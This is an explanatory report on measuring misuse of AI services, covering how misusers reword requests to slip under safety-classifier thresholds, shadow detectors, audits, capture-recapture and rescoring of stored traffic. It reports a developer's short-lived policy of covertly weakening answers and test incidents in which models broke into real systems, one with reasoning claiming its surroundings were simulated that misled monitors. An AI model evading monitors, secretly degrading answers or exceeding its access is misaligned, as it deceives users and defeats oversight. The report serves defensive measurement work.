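Flags rise by 31% while the number of harmful requests getting through falls by 30%. Anyone who measured misuse by the flag rate would conclude that misuse had got worse. A reviewer who judged requests one at a time would also conclude that the system had become less accurate, because each of the 360 new true flags would look like a mistake.

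The developer can avoid both errors by keeping the old classifier running and reporting its flags separately. Those flags would stay at 1,800, which shows that the whole increase came from the new monitor. The developer can also run the new monitor on stored traffic, as far back as its retention rules allow, to estimate how many campaigns were already active in earlier months.

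## Misusers who learn what the classifier lets through

Some misusers keep a harmful request in one piece but reword it until the classifier no longer flags it. They still get what they wanted from the same service, so misuse continues while recall falls, as in world C. Researchers have studied this kind of adaptation for more than twenty years, mostly in spam filtering and in decisions such as lending and school admissions.

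### Who moves below the threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by how many books their parents own, because that number predicts how well children do. Parents who find out can buy books that nobody will read. The paper models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who knows how it works, alters the input only if passing is worth more than the money or effort the change takes.

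For an AI service, let x be the suspicion score of a misuser's request, from 0 to 100, and let the classifier flag any score of T or more. The misuser gains G if the request passes. Each point he takes off the score costs him k, in time spent rewording or in a less useful answer. Getting just under the threshold costs about k(x − T), so he rewords the request if:

k(x − T) < G, or equivalently x < T + G/k

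Suppose the threshold is 60, the gain is $100 and lowering a request's score costs $5 per point, so it is worth lowering the score by at most 20 points. A misuser whose request scores 70 pays about $50 and comes out $50 ahead. If the request scores 90, he would have to pay $150, so he leaves it unchanged. The table applies this rule to the 2,000 harmful requests from the running example, with scores spread evenly between 50 and 100.

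| Original score | Harmful requests | What the misusers do | Flags before | Flags after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | 400 | Nothing, since they already pass | 0 | 0 |
| 60 to 80 | 800 | Reword to just under 60 | 800 | 0 |
| 80 to 100 | 800 | Nothing, since rewording costs too much | 800 | 800 |

True flags fall from 1,600 to 800. There are still 1,000 false flags, so the total falls from 2,600 to 1,800, even though every misuser still wants the same thing as before.

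Jury can allow for this in advance. If the developer lowers the threshold to 40, a misuser whose request scores 60 or more would have to spend at least $100 to gain $100, so he doesn't bother, and true flags return to 1,600. But harmless requests that score between 40 and 60, probably thousands of them, now trigger flags too. Hardt and colleagues let innocent people reword as well, but Jury's payoff depends only on whether the right people pass in the end, so a chemist who has to spend an hour rewording a harmless question counts as a success.

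The developer also has to know roughly what passing is worth to misusers. If passing were worth $200, people with scores of up to 80 would get past the new threshold. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was very inaccurate.

### The classifier against the adversary

An earlier model, from *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), concerns spammers alone. The filter adds up the evidence from each feature of an email and blocks the email if the total is too high. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would bring the total below the limit, and makes them only if they cost less than the spam would earn. The developer then builds the best filter against that strategy. In experiments, this filter sometimes did far better than an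 ordinary one.

Dalvi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary drift, in which the data change for reasons unrelated to the filter. Spammers change their emails because of the filter, so each new version of the filter gives them a reason to change again. The researchers mostly analyse one move by each side and assume that both sides know all the relevant costs and how the filter works, which they admit is unlikely in practice.

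Later theory changed the order of play and relaxed some of these assumptions. Hardt and colleagues had Jury anticipate the response before publishing anything, and they found efficient methods for simple costs such as the linear one above. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge and studied how an adversary could learn enough about a classifier to get past it. Calculating a permanent solution may be impractical, however. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, there is in general no efficient way to find even a classifier that no small change would improve.

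Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits, such as a lender checking an applicant's income. In their model, people stop gaming the classifier when:

pΔ ≥ rent

Here p is the chance that an audit catches a misuser, Δ is everything the misuser loses if caught, including the benefit they were after, and the rent is their profit from gaming the classifier if nobody checks. In the example, the rent is $50 for a request that originally scored 70. If later audits catch 10% of reworded requests and being caught costs $500, the expected loss is also $50, so only misusers whose requests scored below 70 still reword them. Classifier flags on harmful requests rise from 800 to 1,200.

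A 1% chance of losing $5,000 would deter the same people, but each mistaken accusation would do more damage. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear this damage prefers harsh penalties and few checks, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers milder penalties and more checks. For an AI service, the penalty, Δ, may be small whatever the developer prefers, because a banned misuser can often get another account.

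### What each response tells the misuser

AI companies don't publish their classifiers' thresholds, but users can learn about them from what the service refuses and what it answers. This is why Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution. Users can also share what they learn, so a refusal one person receives may help many others.

A developer can limit this information by acting later or by recording the flag without acting on it.

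| Response | What the misuser learns | Harm allowed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Visible block | At once, that this request triggered a flag | None from this request, but more later if he adapts |
| Delayed action, such as a ban a week later | That something he did that week was noticed | Everything the model answered before the ban |
| Silent flag | Nothing | Everything, until the developer acts |

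Suppose a misuser plans five batches of 20 harmful requests. Visible blocking stops 80% of the first batch, but he learns from the refusals, and it stops only 40% of each later batch. He gets 4 answers from the first batch and 12 from each of the other four, 52 in all. With silent flagging, he gets all 100. With a ban after each batch, he gets 20 if the first ban keeps him out, but 100 if he always returns with a new account. Banning him after each batch therefore gives him fewer answers than visible blocking in this example only if he completes no more than two batches.

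Whether delay is acceptable also depends on how much harm a single answer could do. Delay may be acceptable for spam, but not for a request where one answer could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies combine immediate and delayed checks. Anthropic's plan for its stricter safeguards pairs classifiers that block in real time with more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks offline. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for language models, OpenAI uses a slower model called Safety Reasoner to assess content selected by smaller classifiers, and sometimes runs it separately so that it doesn't delay the reply.

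To compare such arrangements, a developer should measure what misusers obtained before it caught them. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) studies groups of software agents that gather information through harmless-looking queries. It counts what the agents obtained before they were detected, plus everything they obtained in attacks the detector missed.

In June 2026, Anthropic tried something more secretive than a silent flag. Its Fable 5 safeguard against building competing models deliberately weakened answers without telling the user, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) includes the company's explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes time. Anthropic said it could target invisible safeguards more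 narrowly and release the model quickly with few false positives.

The theory supports that reasoning, but the policy lasted about a day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' concern that the secrecy would interfere with academic testing and make it hard to trust the company's models. If innocent users don't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer, they can't appeal and may rely on it. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the company as saying that flagged requests would visibly go to a weaker model and that software developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

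### A detector kept only for measurement

A developer can also run a second detector whose scores never affect what users see. Misusers get no refusals from it, so they can't learn which wordings it misses. It is a little like the hidden car-tracking devices described earlier, but it is meant to measure misuse. It deters nobody if the developer never acts on its scores.

Suppose this detector has a recall of 0.7, so it initially picks out 1,400 of the 2,000 harmful requests. If half of the harmful requests disappear, as in worlds A and B, it picks out 700. If misusers reword their requests to get past the blocking classifier, as in world C, it may still pick out 1,400 while the blocking classifier's true flags halve. The detector can therefore reveal world C, but it can't distinguish A from B.

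Comparing two classifiers' scores exposes reworded prompts only to the extent that the rewording lowers one score and not the other. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on 49 harmful prompts that an automated attack had altered until one classifier scored them as safe. Comparing those scores with those of a second classifier that the attack had not targeted exposed 37 of the prompts (76%). The best second classifier exposed 94%. In another test, the attacker had full access to two closely related classifiers and targeted both, and 11 of 20 prompts got past both. Most misusers have no such access, but the result is a reason for the developer to use a second classifier that differs from the one that blocks prompts, and to keep its details private.

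If rewording reduced the second detector's recall from 0.7 to 0.5, it would flag 1,000 harmful requests, and the developer might wrongly conclude that misuse had fallen by 29%. People also need to review the requests it flags. One language model that Leong tried as a second detector flagged 84% of the altered prompts and 0.7% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag about 70,000 harmless requests in the running example, and about 98% of the requests it flagged would be harmless. Reviewers could read a random sample of them to estimate how many are harmful.

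The nearest real example is the shadow deployment by Cunningham and colleagues described earlier. But it was a trial of a system that Anthropic intended to use for blocking, so misusers could start learning from its refusals once blocking began.

Relying on a detector like this is unethical if the developer has good reason to think someone is getting help with serious violence and stays silent to preserve its measurements. It is also hard to defend if the detector is much better than the blocking classifier at finding grave misuse, because the developer should then use it to block. Running it a month late on stored conversations doesn't solve the problem, because the developer has chosen to learn of the misuse too late to stop it.

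One compromise is to let reviewers act on the most serious cases and record each exception. Misusers would learn very little if reviewers acted on only 10 of the 1,400 cases. But acting on most of them would turn the detector into another form of delayed enforcement, and its readings would gradually lose their advantage as misusers learned what it catches.

### Traces of adaptation in the service's own data

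Adaptation can leave several traces, although each has other possible causes.

| Trace | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
| Flags jump when the developer releases a retrained classifier, drop soon afterwards and then decay | People give up after being refused |
| A refusal, then a reworded request that passes | An innocent user is correcting a mistaken refusal |
| Recall falls on recent harmful examples but not on old ones | Language or topics have changed for everyone |
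| Scores bunch just under the threshold | A popular harmless prompt happens to score there |

A retrained classifier may catch wordings that the old one missed, which makes flags jump. If the most active misusers adapt within days and others follow more slowly, flags fall quickly at first and then more gradually. Deterrence can produce the same curve, but the next retrained classifier can help distinguish the two. Flags should jump again when it is released if misusers had adapted, but rise little if they had given up.

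A drop in flags within hours of an update to the AI model suggests a fault in the classifier. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that very small model updates can silently break classifiers that work from the model's internal representations of text, and recommends retraining the classifier after every update.

A developer can track rewording by counting how often a user sends a similar request within, say, an hour of a refusal, and how many of those later requests pass. In the running example, 1,000 of the 2,600 original flags were mistakes, and the users who were wrongly flagged had good reason to try again. The developer should therefore review a sample of the reworded requests before treating a rise in rewording as a rise in evasion.

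To track recall, the developer needs harmful examples sorted by date. Suppose an unchanged classifier catches 80% of January's examples but only 40% of June's. The requests must have changed. If a second detector, used only for measurement, catches 70% of both sets, misusers have probably adapted to the blocking classifier. If both detectors do worse on June's examples, general drift is more likely. The June examples must include misuse that the classifier missed. Accounting for that misuse takes separate methods such as capture-recapture, which estimates the total from the overlap between independent searches.

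Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured this kind of decline with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The detector didn't exist when the jailbreaks were written, so the rise reflects changes in jailbreaks aimed at other systems. The share might have risen faster if misusers had been able to see what the detector blocked.

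### A test for bunching

A misuser who rewords only as much as he needs to will end up just under the threshold. Economists look for taxpayers who report incomes just below a tax bracket in much the same way. To test for this, the developer divides the scores into narrow bands, uses the bands further below the threshold to predict the count in the last band before it, and calculates:

z = (observed count − predicted count) / standard error

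The standard error measures how far the two counts would typically differ by chance, allowing for error in the prediction.

Suppose the bands for scores 56 to 57, 57 to 58 and 58 to 59 contain 170, 160 and 150 requests. Continuing the trend predicts 140 requests in the band from 59 to 60, with a standard error of about 22. If all 800 misusers who reworded their requests landed in that band, it would contain 940 requests, and z would be about 36, far too large to be due to chance.

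But misusers seldom know the threshold that precisely. If the 800 requests were spread evenly between 40 and 60, each band would gain 40. The predicted and observed counts would both rise to 180, so z would be low even though misusers had adapted.

The test also raises false alarms. Chance pushes z above 3 in roughly one test in 740, so a developer that ran the test daily for 50 kinds of misuse would get about 25 false alarms a year. Clusters of similar harmless requests can also cause false alarms, for instance when thousands of students send nearly the same question for a school assignment. Innocent users can also produce genuine bunching by rewording requests that were mistakenly refused.

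Running the test at scores with no threshold shows how often lumps occur without one. Moving the threshold is more informative. If the developer lowers it from 60 to 55, misusers who adapt should gradually reappear just under 55, while students with the same assignment will mostly still score 59.

Leong tested a broader alarm, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the most recent scores and a fixed reference set. It detected 87% of artificial changes, after about 40 requests on average. But those changes replaced harmless requests with mostly harmful ones, which is far more drastic than what would occur on a real service. In the running example, 800 rewordings among ten million requests would move the cumulative distribution by at most 0.00008. Leong also found that false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic unless the alarm was recalibrated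 on similar traffic.

A small change is easier to see when monitoring covers only the traffic most likely to contain harm. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxic online comments, found that monitors focused on harmful content detected shifts that tests on all the traffic missed.

### How long retraining helps

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and the company deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as *Exstill* recounts. By early 2026 Anthropic had rebuilt the system, explaining that jailbreaks had evolved to exploit previously unidentified weaknesses. It reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the new version, meaning a single method that works on most questions in a field. Anthropic doesn't say when attackers began to get past the first version, and it also rebuilt the system to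 reduce running costs, so the interval of about eight months doesn't show how long the first version remained effective.

Fable 5's safeguards may have needed a change much sooner. According to ThreatCluster, a website that compiles security news automatically, the US Commerce Department suspended access to the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a newly discovered jailbreak. Access resumed on 1 July with a new classifier that reportedly blocked over 99% of jailbreak attempts. The timeline doesn't show how many misusers knew of the jailbreak, or whether the classifier kept blocking that share of attempts in later weeks.

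Anthropic also retrains in response to particular misusers. After the study of 832 banned cyber accounts discussed earlier, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and extended its probes to cover more of their behaviour. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic says it used what it learned from every case to strengthen its safeguards. Neither account gives recall figures from before and after the changes, so it is unclear how much the updates helped or for how long. Hughes and colleagues found complaints on forums about short-lived jailbreaks, which suggests developers often respond quickly once a method becomes public.

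Academic tests give clearer figures. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own judgments, with no new human labels after the first month. This reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, added a small system that estimates when the classifier's decisions are likely to be wrong and corrects them. In their simulated deployment, this repaired most episodes of drift without retraining the classifier.

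Retraining a detector on its own labels works only while jailbreaks change gradually. If the detector misses a new kind of jailbreak, it labels those requests harmless, and the next round of training reinforces the error. Piet and colleagues therefore added a separate search that combines a suspected jailbreak with questions known to be harmful and checks whether a model answers them. The search missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector (4.1% at a 1% false positive rate), but it found some new kinds that the detector had missed.

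## Estimating how much misuse the classifier misses

To tell undetected misuse from misuse that was deterred or displaced, a developer needs to know whether the classifier's recall (the share of misuse it flags) has fallen. The developer can read a random sample of the traffic the classifier didn't flag, compare what the classifier flags with what an independent detector flags, plant test requests, or rescore stored traffic with a newer classifier. None of these methods can distinguish deterred misuse from displaced misuse, because both leave the same records on the service.

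### Auditing the traffic that passed

In an audit, reviewers judge a random sample of the requests that the classifier did not flag. If they find h harmful requests among n, and the service had U unflagged requests in all, then about U × h/n harmful requests got through. With F genuine flags in the same period:

recall ≈ F / (F + U × h/n)

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) uses the same formula for document searches, such as a lawyer's search for evidence among millions of files.

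After the fall in flags, the service's nearly ten million unflagged requests include 200 harmful ones in worlds A and B and 1,200 in world C. A sample of 100,000 of them therefore contains 2 harmful requests on average in A and B, and 12 in C. If the developer concludes that it is in world C whenever reviewers find six or more, it will be wrong about 2% of the time, whichever world it is in.

The same sample gives a much rougher estimate of recall itself. If reviewers find two harmful requests, estimated recall is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.97. If they find 12, the estimate is 0.4 and the interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.56.

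Smaller samples can be badly misleading. With 10,000 requests, there is a 30% chance that reviewers in world C find nothing, and the formula then gives a recall of 100%. But finding nothing is compatible with about 3,000 missed misuse requests in total, which would mean a recall of only 0.21. Webber warns about this problem, and adds that people who evaluate their own system have an incentive to keep the sample small because they are then less likely to find a miss. Recall estimates from small samples also tend to be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, true recall was 0.25 but the average estimate was 0.31.

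### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Few companies could pay people to read 100,000 conversations every month, so a language model has to do most of the labelling. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has done this daily for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that this labelling was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review.

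The labeller has its own recall, s, and false positive rate, g, so the share of items it marks as harmful follows the same formula as the flag rate. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of content violates a policy. If the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless content as harmful, about half of what it marks is harmless.

Missed misuse is much rarer than that. A labeller with the same false positive rate would mark about 100 harmless requests in the sample of 100,000, for a total of about 102 in worlds A and B and 112 in world C. If the developer knows s and g, it can correct for these errors, because the true share of harmful items is (share marked − g)/(s − g). But the number of false marks varies by about 10 from sample to sample, which is as large as the difference the developer is looking for. The developer would do better to have people read everything the model marked, which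 is only about a hundred requests, and some of what it didn't mark, to check that it isn't missing much.

To find tasks that misusers have split into harmless-looking requests, the developer has to sample whole accounts, or groups of related accounts, and judge each one as a unit.

### Sampling the high scores more heavily

Most of the requests that reviewers read in a random audit are obviously harmless. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) shows how inefficient random sampling is for rare errors in general. If a random sample contains one such error on average, it has a 37% chance of containing none and a 26% chance of containing at least two, in which case the estimate would be at least double the true value.

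The developer can sample suspicious requests more often and then correct for the oversampling. A request that had probability q of being sampled represents 1/q requests. The developer adds up 1/q for every harmful request the reviewers find, and the total is an estimate of how many the classifier missed.

Suppose that in world C, 95% of the missed requests are among the 1% of unflagged traffic with the highest scores. The developer reviews 4,000 requests from that 1% and 6,000 from the other 99%.

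| | Highest-scoring 1% | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged requests | 100,000 | 9.9 million |
| Harmful requests among them | 1,140 | 60 |
| Requests reviewed | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Weight of each find (1/q) | 25 | 1,650 |
| Harmful requests found, on average | 45.6 | 0.04 |

On average the weighted total is 1,200, as it should be. These 10,000 reviews are about as precise as 100,000 random ones.

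The saving depends on how the missed requests score. Misusers who have learned to reword their requests well may get scores as low as anyone else's. If half of the 1,200 were in the lower band, there would be a 70% chance of finding none of them there, and the developer would estimate about 600. Occasionally it would find one, and the estimate would jump by 1,650. The estimates would still be right on average, but in most months they would be far too low. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) adds that scores are often a poor guide to the true probabilities when the category is rare. A developer could reduce this risk by choosing the sample with a different detector from the one that blocks.

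Pinterest gives every item some chance of selection, including those with no score yet. Its analysts increase the emphasis on high scores only until they find enough violations, because too much emphasis sharply reduces precision. Meta also samples unevenly, for example by checking more views in Facebook Groups if violations are more common there. It still needs very large samples for the rarest violations.

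### What Clio found

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early audit of this kind on an AI service. Clio is an Anthropic system that summarises conversations, groups similar ones and gives each group a title, so analysts can see patterns without reading what individual users wrote. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To check the company's safety classifiers, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score a random sample of Claude.ai conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. For each group of conversations, they compared the average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but there were exceptions. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play. They also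 often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

The 60% and 31% are the closest thing to published recall figures for live traffic on an AI service, but true recall could be higher because some conversations in those groups may have been acceptable. The comparison also assumes the model's score is correct, so it can't detect misuse that both the model and the classifiers missed. A missed conversation doesn't always mean the user got help, because Claude may have refused, so an audit should record refusals separately.

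Clio is much less useful for the gravest misuse because it finds patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it can't identify an isolated example of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour is absent. Unlike role-play, requests for help with nerve agents are probably too rare to form a group.

### Counting the overlap between two detectors

With the capture-recapture method, a biologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and then checking what share of a second catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that others have used the method to estimate how many faults remain in a large computer program. On an AI service, the cases of misuse that the classifier correctly flags correspond to the tagged fish, and the cases found by an independent detector, such as investigators who follow up outside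 tips, correspond to the second catch.

If the classifier catches n₁ harmful requests, the investigators find n₂, and m are on both lists, Chapman's estimator of the total number of harmful requests is:

H = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Adding one to each count reduces the error when the overlap is small. Suppose the classifier has correctly flagged 800 harmful requests and investigators find 100. If the classifier had flagged 80 of those 100, H is about 998, which fits worlds A and B. If it had flagged only 40, H is about 1,972, which fits world C. The investigators' list is in effect a test of the classifier on real misuse, so if the classifier flagged 80% of the requests on it, it probably flagged about 80% of all harmful requests.

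The 95% margins are about ±90 for the first estimate and ±450 for the second, so a hundred good finds are enough to tell the worlds apart, but only if the two detectors find harmful requests independently. The table shows what could happen in world C if they don't, with 2,000 harmful requests in every row.

| How the investigators work | Overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the classifier | 40 | 1,972 |
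| They mostly find blatant requests, as the classifier does | 68 | 1,171 |
| They follow up the classifier's flags | 100 | 800 |
| They search where they know the classifier is weak | 10 | 7,354 |

In the second row, half of the requests are blatant and half are disguised. The classifier catches 75% of the blatant ones and 5% of the disguised ones, while the investigators find 9% and 1%. Both lists consist mainly of blatant requests, so they overlap heavily. The developer therefore concludes that little is left to find, although nearly all the disguised requests are on neither list. This failure is the most worrying because misusers who adapt to the classifier may well become harder for investigators to spot too.

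In the third row, the extreme case, the overlap is complete and recall appears to be 100%. A developer therefore has to record how each investigation began. Anthropic's investigators found the platform behind the chikungunya research because a classifier blocked a request, so that case couldn't go on the second list. The political campaign in Kenya could go on it because the lead came from OpenAI. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, would be a natural source for such a list if the company sorted the cases by the lead that started them.

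Requests from the same campaign aren't independent either, so a hundred finds from one campaign would show little beyond how well the classifier does on that campaign. Mistakes by the investigators push the estimate up. If 20 of their 100 finds in world A were harmless and the classifier had rightly ignored them, the overlap would fall to 64 and H would rise to about 1,244. Epidemiologists face the same problem with unreliable diagnoses, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts the method to such errors.

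Using a random sample as the second list guarantees independence. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) simulated a population in which about 1,000 people, or one in ten, were cases. Estimates of the number of cases from a random sample of 100 alone had a standard deviation of 473, and combining the sample with a first list of cases reduced this to 408. Harmful requests to the AI service are much rarer. In world A, a random sample of 100,000 requests would contain only about ten harmful ones, so the second list would be very short.

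### Planting test requests

A developer can also send its own harmful requests through the service from ordinary-looking accounts and count how many the classifier flags. If it flags 400 of 500, its recall on those requests is 80%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. This test takes little work and doesn't require anyone to read customers' conversations.

Planted requests are especially useful for checking whether the classifier is running at all. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant only for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers and the logging of flags on the platforms where contractors chat with and rate its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access. A flag count for these platforms would have been zero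 during those months, and one planted request would have shown that this was because the classifiers were off.

Planted requests can misstate recall on real misuse because the people who write them can include only what they have thought of. In world C, misusers have found new wordings. If the developer keeps planting requests in the old wordings, the classifier will still flag 80% of them. This gives a precise but wrong estimate of its recall on real misuse, which is 40%.

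The same caution applies to pre-release test scores. Anthropic reported that, in preliminary tests, a classifier for nuclear-weapons questions detected 94.8% of harmful queries and raised no false alarms, but the questions were synthetic.

Red-teaming, in which hired testers try to get past a safeguard, is less limited because the testers can react to what they see. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it expected new weaknesses to appear after deployment and relied on continued testing to help find them. But red-teaming usually measures the rate of successes per attempt, which isn't recall. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that an older design had 2.2 times as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt as one of their newer designs. This is a fair comparison of two systems under similar attack. Over time, though, the rate depends on how skilled the testers are and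 how many half-hearted attempts they make, so a developer that wants to measure a trend should keep the testers' budget, skill and rules as constant as it can.

Audits can supply new material for both kinds of test. Each missed request an audit finds can serve as a template for ten planted requests the following month, provided the team that trains the classifier doesn't see them. If the classifier flags 80% of the planted requests but its estimated recall from the audit is 40%, the developer's tests are out of date.

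### Rescoring old traffic

If the developer has kept a random sample of traffic from each period, it can run one new classifier over all of it, with the same threshold throughout. The ratio between two periods is then:

harmful requests later / harmful requests earlier = (T₂/r₂) / (T₁/r₁)

T is the number of genuine flags from the new classifier in each period, scaled up from the sample to all traffic, and r is its recall in that period. If r is the same in both periods, it cancels out, so the developer can measure the trend without knowing recall.

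| Genuine flags | Before | Later, worlds A and B | Later, world C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| New classifier, recall 0.9 in both periods | 1,800 | 900 | 1,800 |
| New classifier, recall 0.7 before and 0.9 later | 1,400 | 900 | 1,800 |

In the second row, the new classifier shows that misuse has not fallen in world C. In the third row, it recognises recent wordings better than old ones, which may happen because developers train new classifiers largely on recent misuse. Misuse then appears to have risen by 29% in world C, where it was flat, and to have fallen by 36% instead of 50% in worlds A and B. If misusers have invented new methods since the training data ended, the error goes the other way and recent misuse looks too low. A small audit of each period would help to show whether recall was constant.

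Anthropic rescored traffic after it discovered the gap on its contractor platforms. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything people had written in about 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmful and harmless uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

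This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts and somewhat less so about the 133 million exchanges, depending on what Sonnet 5 missed. Staff could find that out only by sampling the material it passed. Even if they read 100,000 random exchanges from that material and found none harmful, as many as 4,000 harmful ones could remain.

An even larger search, which covered Claude's own behaviour in cybersecurity tests rather than misuse by customers, shows how a rescan can go wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), pointed out that the company had not noticed its models' internet access or the break-ins until it looked back through its records. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked what the search had covered and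 whether the three incidents were the only ones.

Anthropic (2026) later explained that the earlier search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts with such signs. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

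Finding all four incidents again is a useful but weak check. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that caught 80% would do so about 41% of the time. The scan's designers also knew what the four looked like. The wider coverage is probably better evidence than the perfect score, since the original failure came from which transcripts the search included.

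Anthropic also ran the three incidents it had studied in depth through new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. The monitors missed the most serious incident because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and they treated this as true. Someone misusing a model could mislead a newer classifier with a cover story in the same way. By this time, offline monitoring was also a regular safeguard for Fable 5, which Anthropic lists alongside classifiers, access controls and safety training.

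### Letting some suspect cases through

Companies that process card payments have a similar problem, because once a model blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. They have solved it by deliberately letting some suspicious payments through. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains that Stripe let through a small random share of the payments its model would have blocked, then waited to see whether the cardholders disputed them.

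In Manapat's invented example, a model scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. The company lets 5% of those through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each stands for 20 payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through normally. Recall is therefore 80,000/90,000, or 0.89.

Letting payments through at the same rate regardless of score wastes money on obvious fraud. Manapat recommends letting through more payments near the threshold and almost none with the highest scores, then weighting each by the inverse of its probability of being let through, as in the weighted audit above. A company can set a monthly budget for the fraud it accepts this way.

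He also describes a model that performed much worse when the company retrained it a year later. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the training data, which was missing much of the fraud because the previous model had blocked it. People often assume instead that fraudsters have adapted, which is sometimes true. An AI developer whose classifier gets worse after retraining should consider whether the training data has the same problem before concluding that misusers have adapted.

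An AI company would learn less from copying Stripe, because reviewers can judge a flagged request by reading it, whether or not the model answers. Misuse is harder to find among the requests the classifier didn't flag. A bank customer who sees a strange payment complains, usually within a couple of months, but the victim of a scam message rarely knows which model wrote it. For minor abuse such as spam, letting a few flagged requests through could still be worthwhile, because the company could compare what those users did next with what users who were refused did.

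Deliberately letting some flagged requests through is out of the question for severe harms. Stripe can calculate the loss from a fraudulent payment and refund it. If the AI service let through 5% of its 800 genuine flags, it would answer 40 more harmful requests in each period, and nobody could sensibly decide how many to allow if they concerned biological weapons.

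## Looking for the missing misuse outside the service

Even if a developer knows that its classifier still catches the same share of misuse, it needs records held by others to find out whether the people who stopped misusing its service gave up or went elsewhere.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence from other developers | The same person misusing another company's model | Downloaded models, companies that don't share |
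| Tips from researchers and journalists | Operations whose results reach the public | Private misuse |
| Incident data from victims | Whether attacks continue | Which model, if any, the attacker used |
| Scans of public servers | Which open-weight models people are hosting | Private machines, the purpose of the requests |
| Download counts | Interest in models without safeguards | What anyone does with them |

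### Other developers' records

Two developers can look for the same misuser on both their services by comparing payment details and the other kinds of evidence used to link accounts on a single service. To establish displacement, they also need to know when the misuser started using each service. Those dates are unclear in the A2Z case described earlier.

Some misusers would have tried the rival anyway, so a move that follows a ban wasn't necessarily caused by it. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 misusers in March, and a rival finds that 40 of them opened accounts with it in April. Suppose also that the developer had detected 1,000 similar misusers but not yet banned them, and 30 of those did the same. The bans then explain only about 10 of the 40 moves, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

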